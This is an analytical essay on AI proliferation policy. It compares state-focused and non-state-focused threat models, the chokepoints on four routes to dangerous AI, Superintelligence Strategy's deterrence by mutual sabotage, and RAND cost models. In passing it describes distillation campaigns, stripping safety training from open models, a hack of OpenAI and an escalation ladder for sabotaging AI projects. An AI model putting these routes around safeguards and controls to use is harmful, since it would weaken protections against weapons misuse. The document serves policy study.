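# Should AI proliferation planning focus on state programs or on non-state actors?

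## The two positions and the ways an actor can obtain dangerous AI

AI proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to people, groups or governments that did not have them before. Most of the worry concerns AI that can help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or break into computer systems. Governments and AI companies have limited resources for slowing the spread. A company has only so many security engineers, and an export agency has only so many inspectors to trace smuggled chips. Diplomats can press a rival government on only a few demands at a time, and they usually have to make a concession elsewhere in return for each one.

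Planners who divide these resources start from a threat model, a statement of who might cause harm, by what route and with what means. In one of two competing threat models, the main concern is non-state actors, meaning individuals, terrorist groups, criminal organisations and others who do not act for a government. In the other it is state programs, meaning AI or weapons efforts that a government runs, funds or directs. A company that fears terrorists will spend on screening customers and filtering its model's answers, while one that fears a foreign intelligence service will spend on vetting its staff and guarding its data centres.

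### Four routes and their chokepoints

An actor can obtain a dangerous capability in four ways. Each has a chokepoint, meaning a scarce input or controlled gateway where someone can refuse access.

The most expensive way to obtain dangerous AI is to train a model. Training takes data, algorithms and compute, which is computing power and comes mostly from specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) explains why chips are the easiest of the three to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold and officials can count, and a handful of firms dominate the key steps of making them. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. The paper also describes the limits of this control. Better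 algorithms and hardware can weaken it, buyers have reasons to smuggle, and some narrow models are dangerous without needing much compute. The paper advises regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, so rules built on its advice would miss a small group training a specialised biology model.

An actor can also steal a model that someone else has trained. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. Leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which makes them attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to governments. The report identified no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is mildly reassuring at best, since a good intelligence service would try to leave no trace and a victim might keep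 quiet. Preventing theft depends mainly on the developer's security. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times account of reviews that found both companies able to keep out criminals but not states. Anthropic disputes those reviews, saying the reviewers had no access to its internal systems.

Most people take a third route and use the model through its developer's service. The developer keeps the weights and runs the model, so it can check who the customer is, filter requests and answers, and close accounts. A determined customer can still copy part of the model's ability without obtaining its weights by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation.

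The last route is to download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may copy. The only point of control is the developer's one-time decision to release it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, noted that after release the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch how people use the model or shut it down. Users can also train the safety behaviour out of their copy. Open models trail closed ones by only six months to a year, according to an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that Zhang cited. On one test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting in August 2025, OpenAI's open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model.

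An actor needs only one of these routes to work, so closing one helps only to the extent that the next easiest route is harder. Strict account checks on the best closed model do little against someone content with a slightly older open one, and any benefit lasts only until open models catch up. Defense also gets harder over time because falling costs steadily give more actors a reason to acquire a given capability, as *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) sets out in a formal model.

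### Who the actors are

In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, uses the rule of thumb that threat equals intent times capability. The five types of actor in this debate differ in both.

An individual usually has little money and no laboratory, though a few want to kill on a large scale. A terrorist group has more people and more patience, and some groups share that aim. Criminal organisations can be very skilled, especially at hacking, but they want income, and mass death would hurt it. A rogue state is a small hostile state, and North Korea is the usual example. It has government scientists and professional hackers but no advanced chip industry, and writers disagree about whether to group rogue states with terrorists or with rival powers. A great power such as the United States or China has all of these resources.

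Labels like these leave out a lot about an actor, and Zhang proposed replacing them with six measurable attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Company practice shows why more precision would help. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published as of April 2026. OpenAI's policy mentions novices and terrorists in connection with weapons. Google DeepMind's has "low to medium resourced actors" for weapons and "well-resourced state actors" for hacking. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers. Google DeepMind already plans around small actors for one harm and states for another, which suggests that the dispute may not have a single answer.

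According to Google DeepMind's policy, the people who would gain the most weapons help from AI probably lack even a cybercrime syndicate's ability to steal model weights. If that is right, a novice who wants a pathogen will use an AI service or download an open model, and better security for the weights will not directly stop them.

The table compares the routes for each actor. It is a first approximation, to be tested against the later cases. "Binds" means that the chokepoint would probably keep the actor from obtaining the most capable models for a useful length of time.

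| Route (chokepoint) | Individual | Terrorist group | Criminal organisation | Rogue state | Great power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model (chips) | Binds, except for small specialised models | Binds, except for small specialised models | Mostly binds | Binds partly; smuggling helps | Delays |
| Steal weights (security) | Probably binds | Probably binds | Binds, with a thin margin | Doubtful | Does not bind |
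| Use the service (account checks, filters) | Binds partly | Binds partly | Weak against false accounts | Weak against front companies | Can slow distillation |
| Download an open model (decision to release) | Only until release | Only until release | Only until release | Only until release | Only until release, and it can build its own |

The theft row deserves the most suspicion. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of a competitor's AI. Getting into a company's network falls short of copying out its best model, but the left-hand side of the row is based on the assumption that small teams cannot do this kind of thing.

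The weakest chokepoint for stopping small actors depends on the companies that publish powerful open models, and several of the most important are Chinese. Zhang noted that open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not said publicly which attackers they worry about. Keeping capable models from terrorists therefore depends partly on decisions made in a rival state.

### Actors who fit neither column

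Some cases fall between state and non-state. States have long worked through hired contractors, volunteer hackers and criminals whom they protect in exchange for favours. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to make this easier, since a government can use commercial tools and deny any involvement. A state-backed criminal gang still behaves like a gang, but it can pursue a target with a state's patience. Insiders are also hard to classify. RAND, the US research institute whose scale companies use to grade attackers on model weights, puts insider threats in the same tier as cybercrime syndicates, but an employee recruited by an intelligence service can be much more capable than that tier implies.

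Companies are the hardest case. In September 2026 three US agencies issued a joint warning about the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The title of the NSA's publication refers to "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies accused the six of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Formally, these firms are businesses using a commercial service. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, described the fraudulent accounts behind campaigns that came to light in February 2026, and the fear that the extracted abilities will reach the Chinese military. Account checks, which planners normally associate with small actors, are therefore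 the most important defence here.

Because of such overlaps, with models, talent and cloud services constantly moving between state and non-state actors, Qi Haotian concluded that commitments between governments cannot be enough without industry and researchers. Qi was a Chinese contributor to Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue.

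### The two positions

The case for planning around non-state actors first runs as follows.

1. Every control now in use works by refusing an actor something: chips, an account, a copy of the weights.
2. A small actor who meets a refusal often has no substitute. A great power has its own laboratories, its own chip makers and its own spies.
3. An engineer or inspector therefore removes more risk when the target is small.
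4. The prospect of retaliation restrains governments, which have cities and leaders to lose. It does far less to restrain an attacker who expects to die.
5. AI adds most to the abilities of people who start with little, so it changes the danger from small actors the most.
6. Rival governments fear the same attackers and can cooperate against them even while they compete. Kyle Chan, in the Brookings essays, proposed shared safety guidelines, exchange of information on misuse and an emergency hotline between Washington and Beijing.

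The case for planning around state programs first starts from the size of the harm.

1. Expected harm depends on how often actors try, how often they succeed and how much damage a success does. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) applies these three terms to terrorism, and they apply equally well to states.
2. Terrorists and lone attackers have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success, because such weapons are hard to build and use.
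3. A state has staff, laboratories and years to work in, so AI help reaches a program that can finish the job.
4. Keeping small actors from the most advanced models buys months, because open models follow and costs fall.
5. No existing chokepoint stops a great power. Only its leaders' choices can, and influencing those takes deterrence or agreement, both of which demand attention from the top of government.

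Step 2 is the weak premise in both arguments. In the first, it holds up well for actors who train models but badly for those who download them. In the second, it relies on a record of failed attacks that mostly predates capable AI models, and whether such models remove the old obstacles is disputed. Step 3 has some support from developers. Zhang cited Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could not rule out its Claude Opus 4.6 model helping "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction.

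### Three versions of the state-centred view

People who think states matter most disagree about what to do about them. Some want to stay ahead of a particular rival, and they favour chip controls aimed at that country, tight security and fast development at home. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, for example, Yusuf Mahmood described Chinese theft, espionage and distillation as threats that Washington must pre-empt. Others want to deter the rival. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because they expect others to sabotage it.

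A third group wants a treaty that binds every state, including their own. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives their reasoning: stopping the use of weights becomes very hard once they reach malicious actors or the public, so authorities could prevent the training instead.

These versions of a state focus conflict with each other. A treaty needs inspectors inside data centres, but a government trying to stay ahead wants to keep them out. Deterrence by sabotage works only if a rival's facilities remain open to attack, which is hard to reconcile with advice to make everyone's weights as secure as possible. A planner who decides to focus on states therefore still has to choose among these approaches.

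### Two meanings of "centre"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "focus". Saying that planning should focus on an actor can mean that this actor poses the largest danger, or that additional effort would do the most good against it.

Extra effort can do more good against the smaller danger, as an invented example shows. Suppose state programs account for 100 units of expected harm over some period and non-state actors for 20. A government can fund one more team, which would cut either the non-state harm by 10 per cent or the state harm by 1 per cent. The team would prevent 2 units of harm by working on non-state actors and 1 by working on states, so it should work on non-state actors even though states remain the larger danger. If it could cut the state harm by 3 per cent, it would prevent 3 units there and should work on states instead.

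Steps 1 to 3 of the first argument are about the next unit of effort, while steps 1 to 3 of the second are about size. The two sets are compatible, and much of the disagreement might go away if each side stated which question it was answering.

Statisticians ran into this problem in counterterrorism years ago. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, showed that the formula US agencies used to rank targets cannot tell a defender how best to divide resources, partly because attackers adapt. Cox preferred models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defence before choosing one. For AI, planners would need to ask what an actor will do when one route is closed. The "tenth" in the example above shrinks quickly if the people the team turns away can download something nearly as good.

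The two positions still conflict to some extent even when everyone is clear about the question. Security engineers cannot negotiate treaties, so money moves slowly between the security and diplomacy budgets, and the two positions can often share them. They compete more directly for senior diplomatic attention, because a president who spends time with a rival on terrorist misuse has less time for the rival's own program. Michael O'Hanlon, replying to Chan in the Brookings essays, doubted that governments could choose the order so freely. He supported Chan's measures against small actors but expected them to work only if the major powers acted with shared purpose instead of turning the technology on each other. On that view, a government that neglects the rivalry between states will also do worse against terrorists.

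## Superintelligence Strategy (2025): deny terrorists, deter rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the clearest proposal for using different tools on states and non-state actors. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, although much of their plan concerns far less capable models. They want great powers to deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, and all governments to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors". The rest of the plan, on economic and military competition, is mostly about chip factories and drones and is less relevant here.

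### Why the actors get different tools

Their argument runs in four steps.

1. A threat works by changing what an opponent decides to do. The opponent must have something to lose, believe the threat and be able to hold back.
2. A great power meets those conditions. Its government puts survival first, and its largest AI projects run in data centres that a rival can find and damage.
3. Terrorists are less predictable, and a threat to wreck data centres means nothing to a group that has none.
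4. Governments therefore cannot rely on changing what terrorists want, and have to limit what terrorists are able to do.

Hendrycks and colleagues therefore sort actors by whether threats can deter them, and do not have to decide which danger is larger or where an extra inspector would be more useful.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes sabotage against a state's bid for AI dominance and denial against terrorists. Neither covers a large state that quietly uses AI to improve an existing biological weapons program. Hendrycks and colleagues presumably leave that to ordinary deterrence. But they also warn that victims may find AI-assisted hacking harder to trace, and a government that expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation.

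*Superintelligence Strategy* defines rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", but the case for including pariah states is weaker. The paper argues that a standoff between AI powers needs governments that read threats correctly and respond rationally. It doubts that rogue regimes would, so it proposes keeping large stocks of chips out of their hands. Yet a pariah state has territory, buildings and leaders who want to survive, so step 2 applies to it at least in part. The paper also notes that North Korea has stolen billions through hacking, which looks like a fairly rational way for a sanctioned government to raise money. North Korea's hackers are also more skilled than a typical terrorist group's, so defences built to stop terrorists may not stop them.

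### Three kinds of denial

The first barrier is control of advanced AI chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat like enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, where tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the declared chips were still in place. Chipmakers could also add controls through firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. A chip can estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known landmarks, and it could then shut down in the wrong country.

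*Superintelligence Strategy* justifies tracking AI chips by citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence about who can build the best model in a given year, but weaker evidence about terrorists, who need a model good enough for one purpose and may be able to download it. The paper's example of smuggling is a buyer in Singapore who reroutes licensed chips to China. A small group has little use for thousands of smuggled chips, so a chip register would mostly catch states and the companies that supply them.

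*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends securing model weights against well-financed terrorist groups and ideologically motivated insiders. This requires about SL3 or SL4 on RAND's five-level scale, rather than the SL5 needed against the most capable states. The paper ranks a developer publishing dangerous weights as a greater concern than a superpower stealing them, because publication gives everyone the model permanently. It therefore proposes an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

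The remaining measures protect models that customers reach through a developer's service. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to weapons. They would also check who their customers are, so that a verified virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Hendrycks and colleagues expect each of these safeguards to fail sometimes, so they rely on having several. They prefer legal liability to licensing because best practice changes too fast for an agency to write it into rules. A developer whose model helped cause a great harm would be presumed partly responsible.

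Hendrycks and colleagues think rival powers will cooperate on denying AI to terrorists out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's loose uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme, and it still wants Russia to track its fissile material. They suggest that if the United States guarded AI chips similarly, China might do the same.

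The shared interest is probably real, but acting on it would burden the two governments unequally. An honest chip register would show each government how much compute its rival has, which military planners would want to hide. A ban on publishing the most dangerous weights would hurt China more than the United States if Chinese companies continued to rely on open release to win users.

### When a technology should spread

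Most technologies with both good and harmful uses spread freely, so denying access to one needs a justification. Hendrycks and colleagues offer a short flowchart for deciding when denial is justified. If a technology favours defenders over attackers, they would let it spread. If it favours attackers and the harm could grow to a catastrophic scale, they would limit access. They call the remaining cases debatable. A better lock-picking tool, for example, helps burglars, but each burglary harms one household, so people can reasonably disagree about restricting it.

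*Superintelligence Strategy* places AI for biology and for attacks on infrastructure in the restricted category. A virus copies itself, so a small release can become a pandemic while scientists are still looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Infrastructure is vulnerable because of "patch lag". Power and water systems often run software with known flaws for years because operators cannot interrupt the service, the software's maker has closed, or other equipment depends on the old version. Defenders have to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one.

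The biological half of this seems strong to me only on speed, because it addresses how long cures take but doesn't address how hard it is to make the virus.

The case for restricting AI that could help attack infrastructure depends on how quickly owners patch their software. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Chrome, which gets frequent updates, holds up much better than a water plant's control system, although the same AI model could search both for flaws. Faster patching would therefore protect some software without restricting any model. The paper partly reflects this point by describing denial as a temporary measure that gives governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Critics of denial, such as the policy analyst Helen Toner, stress how quickly that time runs out as costs fall.

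### How mutual sabotage would work

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats of sabotage to deter great powers. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state's bid for AI dominance succeeds, its rivals are at its mercy, and if that state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals lose either way, so they have reason to sabotage the bid without knowing which outcome is coming.

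The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that matches a world-class researcher and works at 100 times human pace. Even if this only made research ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

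Sabotage would start small and climb a ladder.

1. Spies get into a developer's messages, devices and offices.
2. Saboteurs covertly steal weights, spoil training runs or make chips fail more often. Training runs go wrong unpredictably anyway, which gives the saboteurs cover.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites physically.
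5. The conflict widens to many data centres at once, or to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe this standoff already exists by default, but that governments have to maintain it. They argue that every side must know the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. In their view, states should improve their cyberattacks so that they do not need missiles, and build data centres far from cities. States should also let rivals inspect AI projects, so that saboteurs can leave ordinary chatbot services alone. They should not fortify data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles. Fortifying would be expensive in any case, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site takes three to five times as long to build.

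By the same logic, *Superintelligence Strategy* opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which satellites could spot and China would not tolerate. It also dismisses a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME opinion piece by the same authors, asks readers to consider how Washington might respond if Beijing were ahead and close to self-improving AI.

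### Would rivals see the danger in time?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make nuclear deterrence dependable. They judged that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear red line and clear visibility, and that it is uncertain whether MAIM has the other three. A nuclear launch is a single event that the other side can detect within minutes, but a government could approach superintelligence by adding a little more compute and automation each month, and no single step would seem to justify a war.

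In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold described two mistakes the United States might make. It might see China stockpiling chips and launch sabotage, when Beijing was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might overlook a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. Arnold considers chips and data centres a poor guide to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers spend on frontier models, surprised senior US officials. A government that fears noticing a rival's breakthrough too late may strike early, which gives a rival that knows this a reason to strike first.

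In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these critics and named the intelligence recursion as a usable red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks. They replied that in most projections it takes months to years. They also argued that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

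That comparison is weaker than it looks. Everyone notices a blackout, so a vague threshold does little harm, but how much of a company's research its AI does unaided is difficult to measure, even for the company itself. DeepSeek-R1 is also imperfect evidence for Arnold, because running thousands of AI researchers at once would need far more computing power than it takes to train one model cheaply, and would be harder to hide. But from outside, chips running AI researchers look much like chips answering customers. Telling them apart takes either very good spies or inspections, and inspections need the rival's consent.

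### Would sabotage work, and would it deter?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique, and Mazarr restated its main objections in early 2026 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. One objection is that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney added that owners can rebuild data centres or move training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja point to the billions of dollars of hardware that frontier training needs, lax security at most AI companies, and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Their evidence makes a long delay plausible, but a permanent stop would be much harder.

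The RAND group also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. Suppose a government values winning at 100, spends 5 on the attempt and gets nothing if it complies or fails. Trying is then worthwhile unless sabotage works more than 95 per cent of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might race anyway. They expect warning attacks, the cost of protecting the project and fear of further escalation to make an attempt less worthwhile. If the attempt cost 50 in the example, sabotage would need to work only half the time to deter it. But fear of further escalation is largely fear of war, so the threat deters best when a wider war is a serious possibility.

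A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to explain why nuclear deterrence is easier. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the damage an attacker suffers if a first strike fails, *I* the cost of acting and *π* the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. Striking pays only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a strike with a 50% chance of success is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than 102. At a 10% chance, winning must be worth more than 910. This threshold keeps rising as the enemy's ability to retaliate becomes more secure, and because waiting is safe, both sides wait.

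In the model's AI race, waiting is unsafe because the winner dominates everyone and nobody can retaliate afterwards. If the leader loses control of its AI, the follower is ruined as well. MAIM can be read as an attempt to make waiting safe again, since a country that holds back could still sabotage one that does not, though how well this protects it depends on how well the sabotage works.

### Would states escalate?

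Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents for preventive attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and in the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program. It carried out neither attack, although China had no bomb until 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage an enrichment plant in Iran, a weaker state, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear development. But an attack on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power, and Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack.

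China's willingness to take that risk would depend on how much it feared American success. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses "trampling" for the possibility that the United States would use AI-enabled dominance to undermine another country's survival. Foreign officials may fear trampling more as AI advances, even if experts remain deeply uncertain whether such dominance is technically possible.

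In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney broke the argument into a chain of three claims and gave each a rough probability. For simplicity, Delaney assumed that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China carries out attacks that delay American development by at least six months (60 per cent).
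- If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying Delaney's three estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as its proponents predict. On the same figures, there is a 30 per cent chance that China never feels threatened enough, and a 28 per cent chance that it does but fails to delay the Americans by that much. In the remaining 17 per cent or so, China attacks and the United States carries on. Sabotage would therefore lead to a confrontation with neither side giving way about two times for every three it restrained the United States. These estimates are one analyst's guesses, and raising each to 80 per cent would double the chance of success to about half.

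Delaney also separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the claim that governments should want it. That claim depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how one values a future that the United States shares with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one.

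The RAND critics warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if no one had proposed MAIM, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections reduce it. This is a fair defence of the ladders and inspections, but it is less convincing for the advice to leave data centres exposed, because an easy target also makes a mistaken attack more tempting.

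### What RAND researchers propose instead

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM rests on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment gives one country control. The United States and China could then formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching each other closely and investing enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would make their societies and AI systems harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War and aims to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient. These proposals conflict with MAIM over how to build AI infrastructure. Mazarr would hide, disperse and harden it, which Hendrycks and colleagues regard as a provocation.

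Mazarr also expects the serious dangers to be separate incidents, such as an individual or group trying to make a pathogen, or an AI system causing harm on its own. He expects few of the deliberate attacks to come from great powers. On this forecast, the deterrence half of *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses a crisis that may never come, and most of the useful work is in denial and resilience. A sudden recursion would reverse that judgement. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers on similar questions, including whether advanced AI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive power. The dispute was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cited Abecassis and *Superintelligence Strategy* for their differing views.

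These critics have objected much less to the denial half of the strategy. Wildeford and Delaney support it, and Mazarr wants Washington and Beijing to coordinate against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

### Where the plan puts the effort

| | Terrorists and pariah states | Rival great powers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Strong enough to keep them out | No attempt to keep out the best spies |
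| Chips | Licences, tracking and inspections | Domestic factories, so that a war over Taiwan does not cut off supply |
| Diplomacy | Agreements on open weights and chip tracking | Red lines, an agreed ladder, inspections |
| Intelligence and cyber forces | Warnings to companies about hackers and insiders | Spying on AI projects and preparing to sabotage them |
| Suggested measure of progress | Number of advanced chips whose location is unknown | Number of unknown software flaws that could disable a major AI project |

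A government could pursue most of the measures in both columns at once. Weight security is an exception, because the same defences have to keep terrorists out while still allowing a rival's spies to get in. Stolen weights also help the weaker power keep up, which gives it less reason to attack. This works only if intelligence services remain far more capable than terrorist groups, and AI that makes small teams better at hacking narrows that gap. If a company then tightened its defences against criminals, it would also shut out the spies whose access MAIM relies on.

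Diplomacy has a similar problem. American negotiators would be asking China to open its chip inventories to help stop terrorists, while their own government prepared to disable Chinese data centres. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that the United States would use the inventories to choose targets.

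## RAND's cost model (2026): which actors a control keeps out, and for how long

Hendrycks and colleagues propose denying AI to terrorists, which helps only while the denial lasts. Sytsma's economic framework, which RAND published in August 2026, gives a way to think about how long that might be. In this framework, an actor acquires a capability once it costs less than it is worth to that actor. The cost is highest when a developer first demonstrates the capability, then falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. A control can therefore weaken even if the policy never changes.

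Export controls and cloud access rules raise the cost of acquiring an AI capability. This deters only actors who value the capability at more than the ordinary price but less than the raised one. Richer actors pay the higher price, and poorer ones could not have afforded the capability even without the controls.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that reproducing a capability costs $100 million when it first appears, and that the cost halves every six months. The capability is worth $1 billion to a great power, $5 million to a criminal group and $50,000 to an individual. If *C* is the starting cost, *V* is what the capability is worth to an actor and *h* is the halving time, the actor has to wait

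*t* = *h* × log₂(*C* / *V*)

For the criminal group, *C* / *V* is 20. The cost must halve about 4.3 times to fall to *V*, which takes 26 months. Suppose a government introduces a control that triples the cost.

| Actor | Worth of the capability | Can afford it without the control | Can afford it with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | $1 billion | At once | At once |
| Criminal group | $5 million | After about 26 months | After about 35 months |
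| Individual | $50,000 | After about 66 months | After about 75 months |

The control delays the group and the individual by the same 9.5 months, because the delay is *h* × log₂(3) and does not depend on *V*. It does not delay the state, because $300 million is still far below $1 billion. Delaying the state at all would require raising the cost more than tenfold on the first day, and more than fortyfold a year later. Even keeping the criminal group out for five years would take a fiftyfold increase.

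The control also affects only one kind of actor at a time. By month 30, the ordinary cost has fallen to about $3 million and the tripled cost to about $9 million. At those costs, the control changes only the group's decision.

Sytsma also considers the burden on the enforcer. As the cost of a capability falls, more actors want it than the government is willing to allow, and the government has to police the rest. Suppose 20 actors want it at first and that number doubles each time the cost halves. After five years, about 20,000 want it. An agency that investigates each one by hand would need a thousand times as many investigators, while software that screens accounts might cost only a little more to run. Sytsma therefore recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. In this framework, failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and policy can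 influence two of them.

For terrorists, who are among the actors who matter most, *V* is better read as a budget than as worth, because a group may value mass killing enormously but can only spend the money it has. For criminals, *V* can rise. If better AI doubled the criminal group's expected takings every year while costs kept halving every six months, the control would keep the group out for about 17 months rather than 26.

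### How fast costs fall and how far open models trail

The six-month halving in the example is close to one published estimate. Kembery's *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) cites a calculation by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level falls about a thousandfold in five years. On that trend, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car in 2029. This assumes the trend holds for five more years, and the training cost excludes much of what a small group would lack, such as experienced engineers. Kembery also warns that progress in shrinking models might reach a limit.

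Kembery cited a second estimate, by Ho and colleagues, that the algorithms behind language models double in efficiency every 8.4 months. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 5.3 to 13 months. This estimate covers only algorithms, and cheaper chips would make the total cost fall faster. The table applies these rates to the worked example.

| Cost halves every | Criminal group can afford it after | Individual can afford it after | Delay from tripling the cost |
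|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 months | 23 months | 58 months | 8 months |
| 6 months | 26 months | 66 months | 9.5 months |
| 8.4 months | 36 months | 92 months | 13 months |
| 13 months | 56 months | 143 months | 21 months |

The individual gains access in under five years at one end of the range and in about twelve at the other. The same control delays access for less time when costs fall faster, which is when a government would most want the delay. Both estimates date from 2024 or earlier. Kembery suggested that frontier models able to do AI research could speed up the decline in costs by finding the more efficient algorithms that cheaper models need.

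For small actors, though, the cost of training may hardly matter. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) pointed out that running a finished model is vastly cheaper than creating one, so many more actors can afford to misuse a frontier model than to build it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else pays only the running cost. If someone released an open model with the capability in the example after 12 months, the top of Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, the criminal group would get it 14 months sooner than the cost curve implies, and the individual 54 months sooner. Tripling the cost of training would slow them only if it also slowed the company that published the model, and a large company could probably afford the increase.

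The lag of six months to a year is an average over general abilities, and a particular dangerous skill could take more or less time to appear in open models. The popularity of open models is a poorer guide to whether they have such a skill. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, published figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. This shows that they are cheap and good enough for a lot of ordinary work, but not that they can help with a sophisticated attack.

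Distillation, which copies ability from better models, probably shortens the lag. But according to Just Security's analysis of the campaigns disclosed in February 2026, outsiders can hardly measure how much ability any one campaign transfers, so it is unclear how much longer the lag would be if companies stopped distillation.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The same falling costs led Toner to argue against denial in April 2025, more than a year before RAND's framework appeared. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agreed with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced AI could make mass attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them and that society is not ready, but disagreed that strict, lasting denial is the answer.

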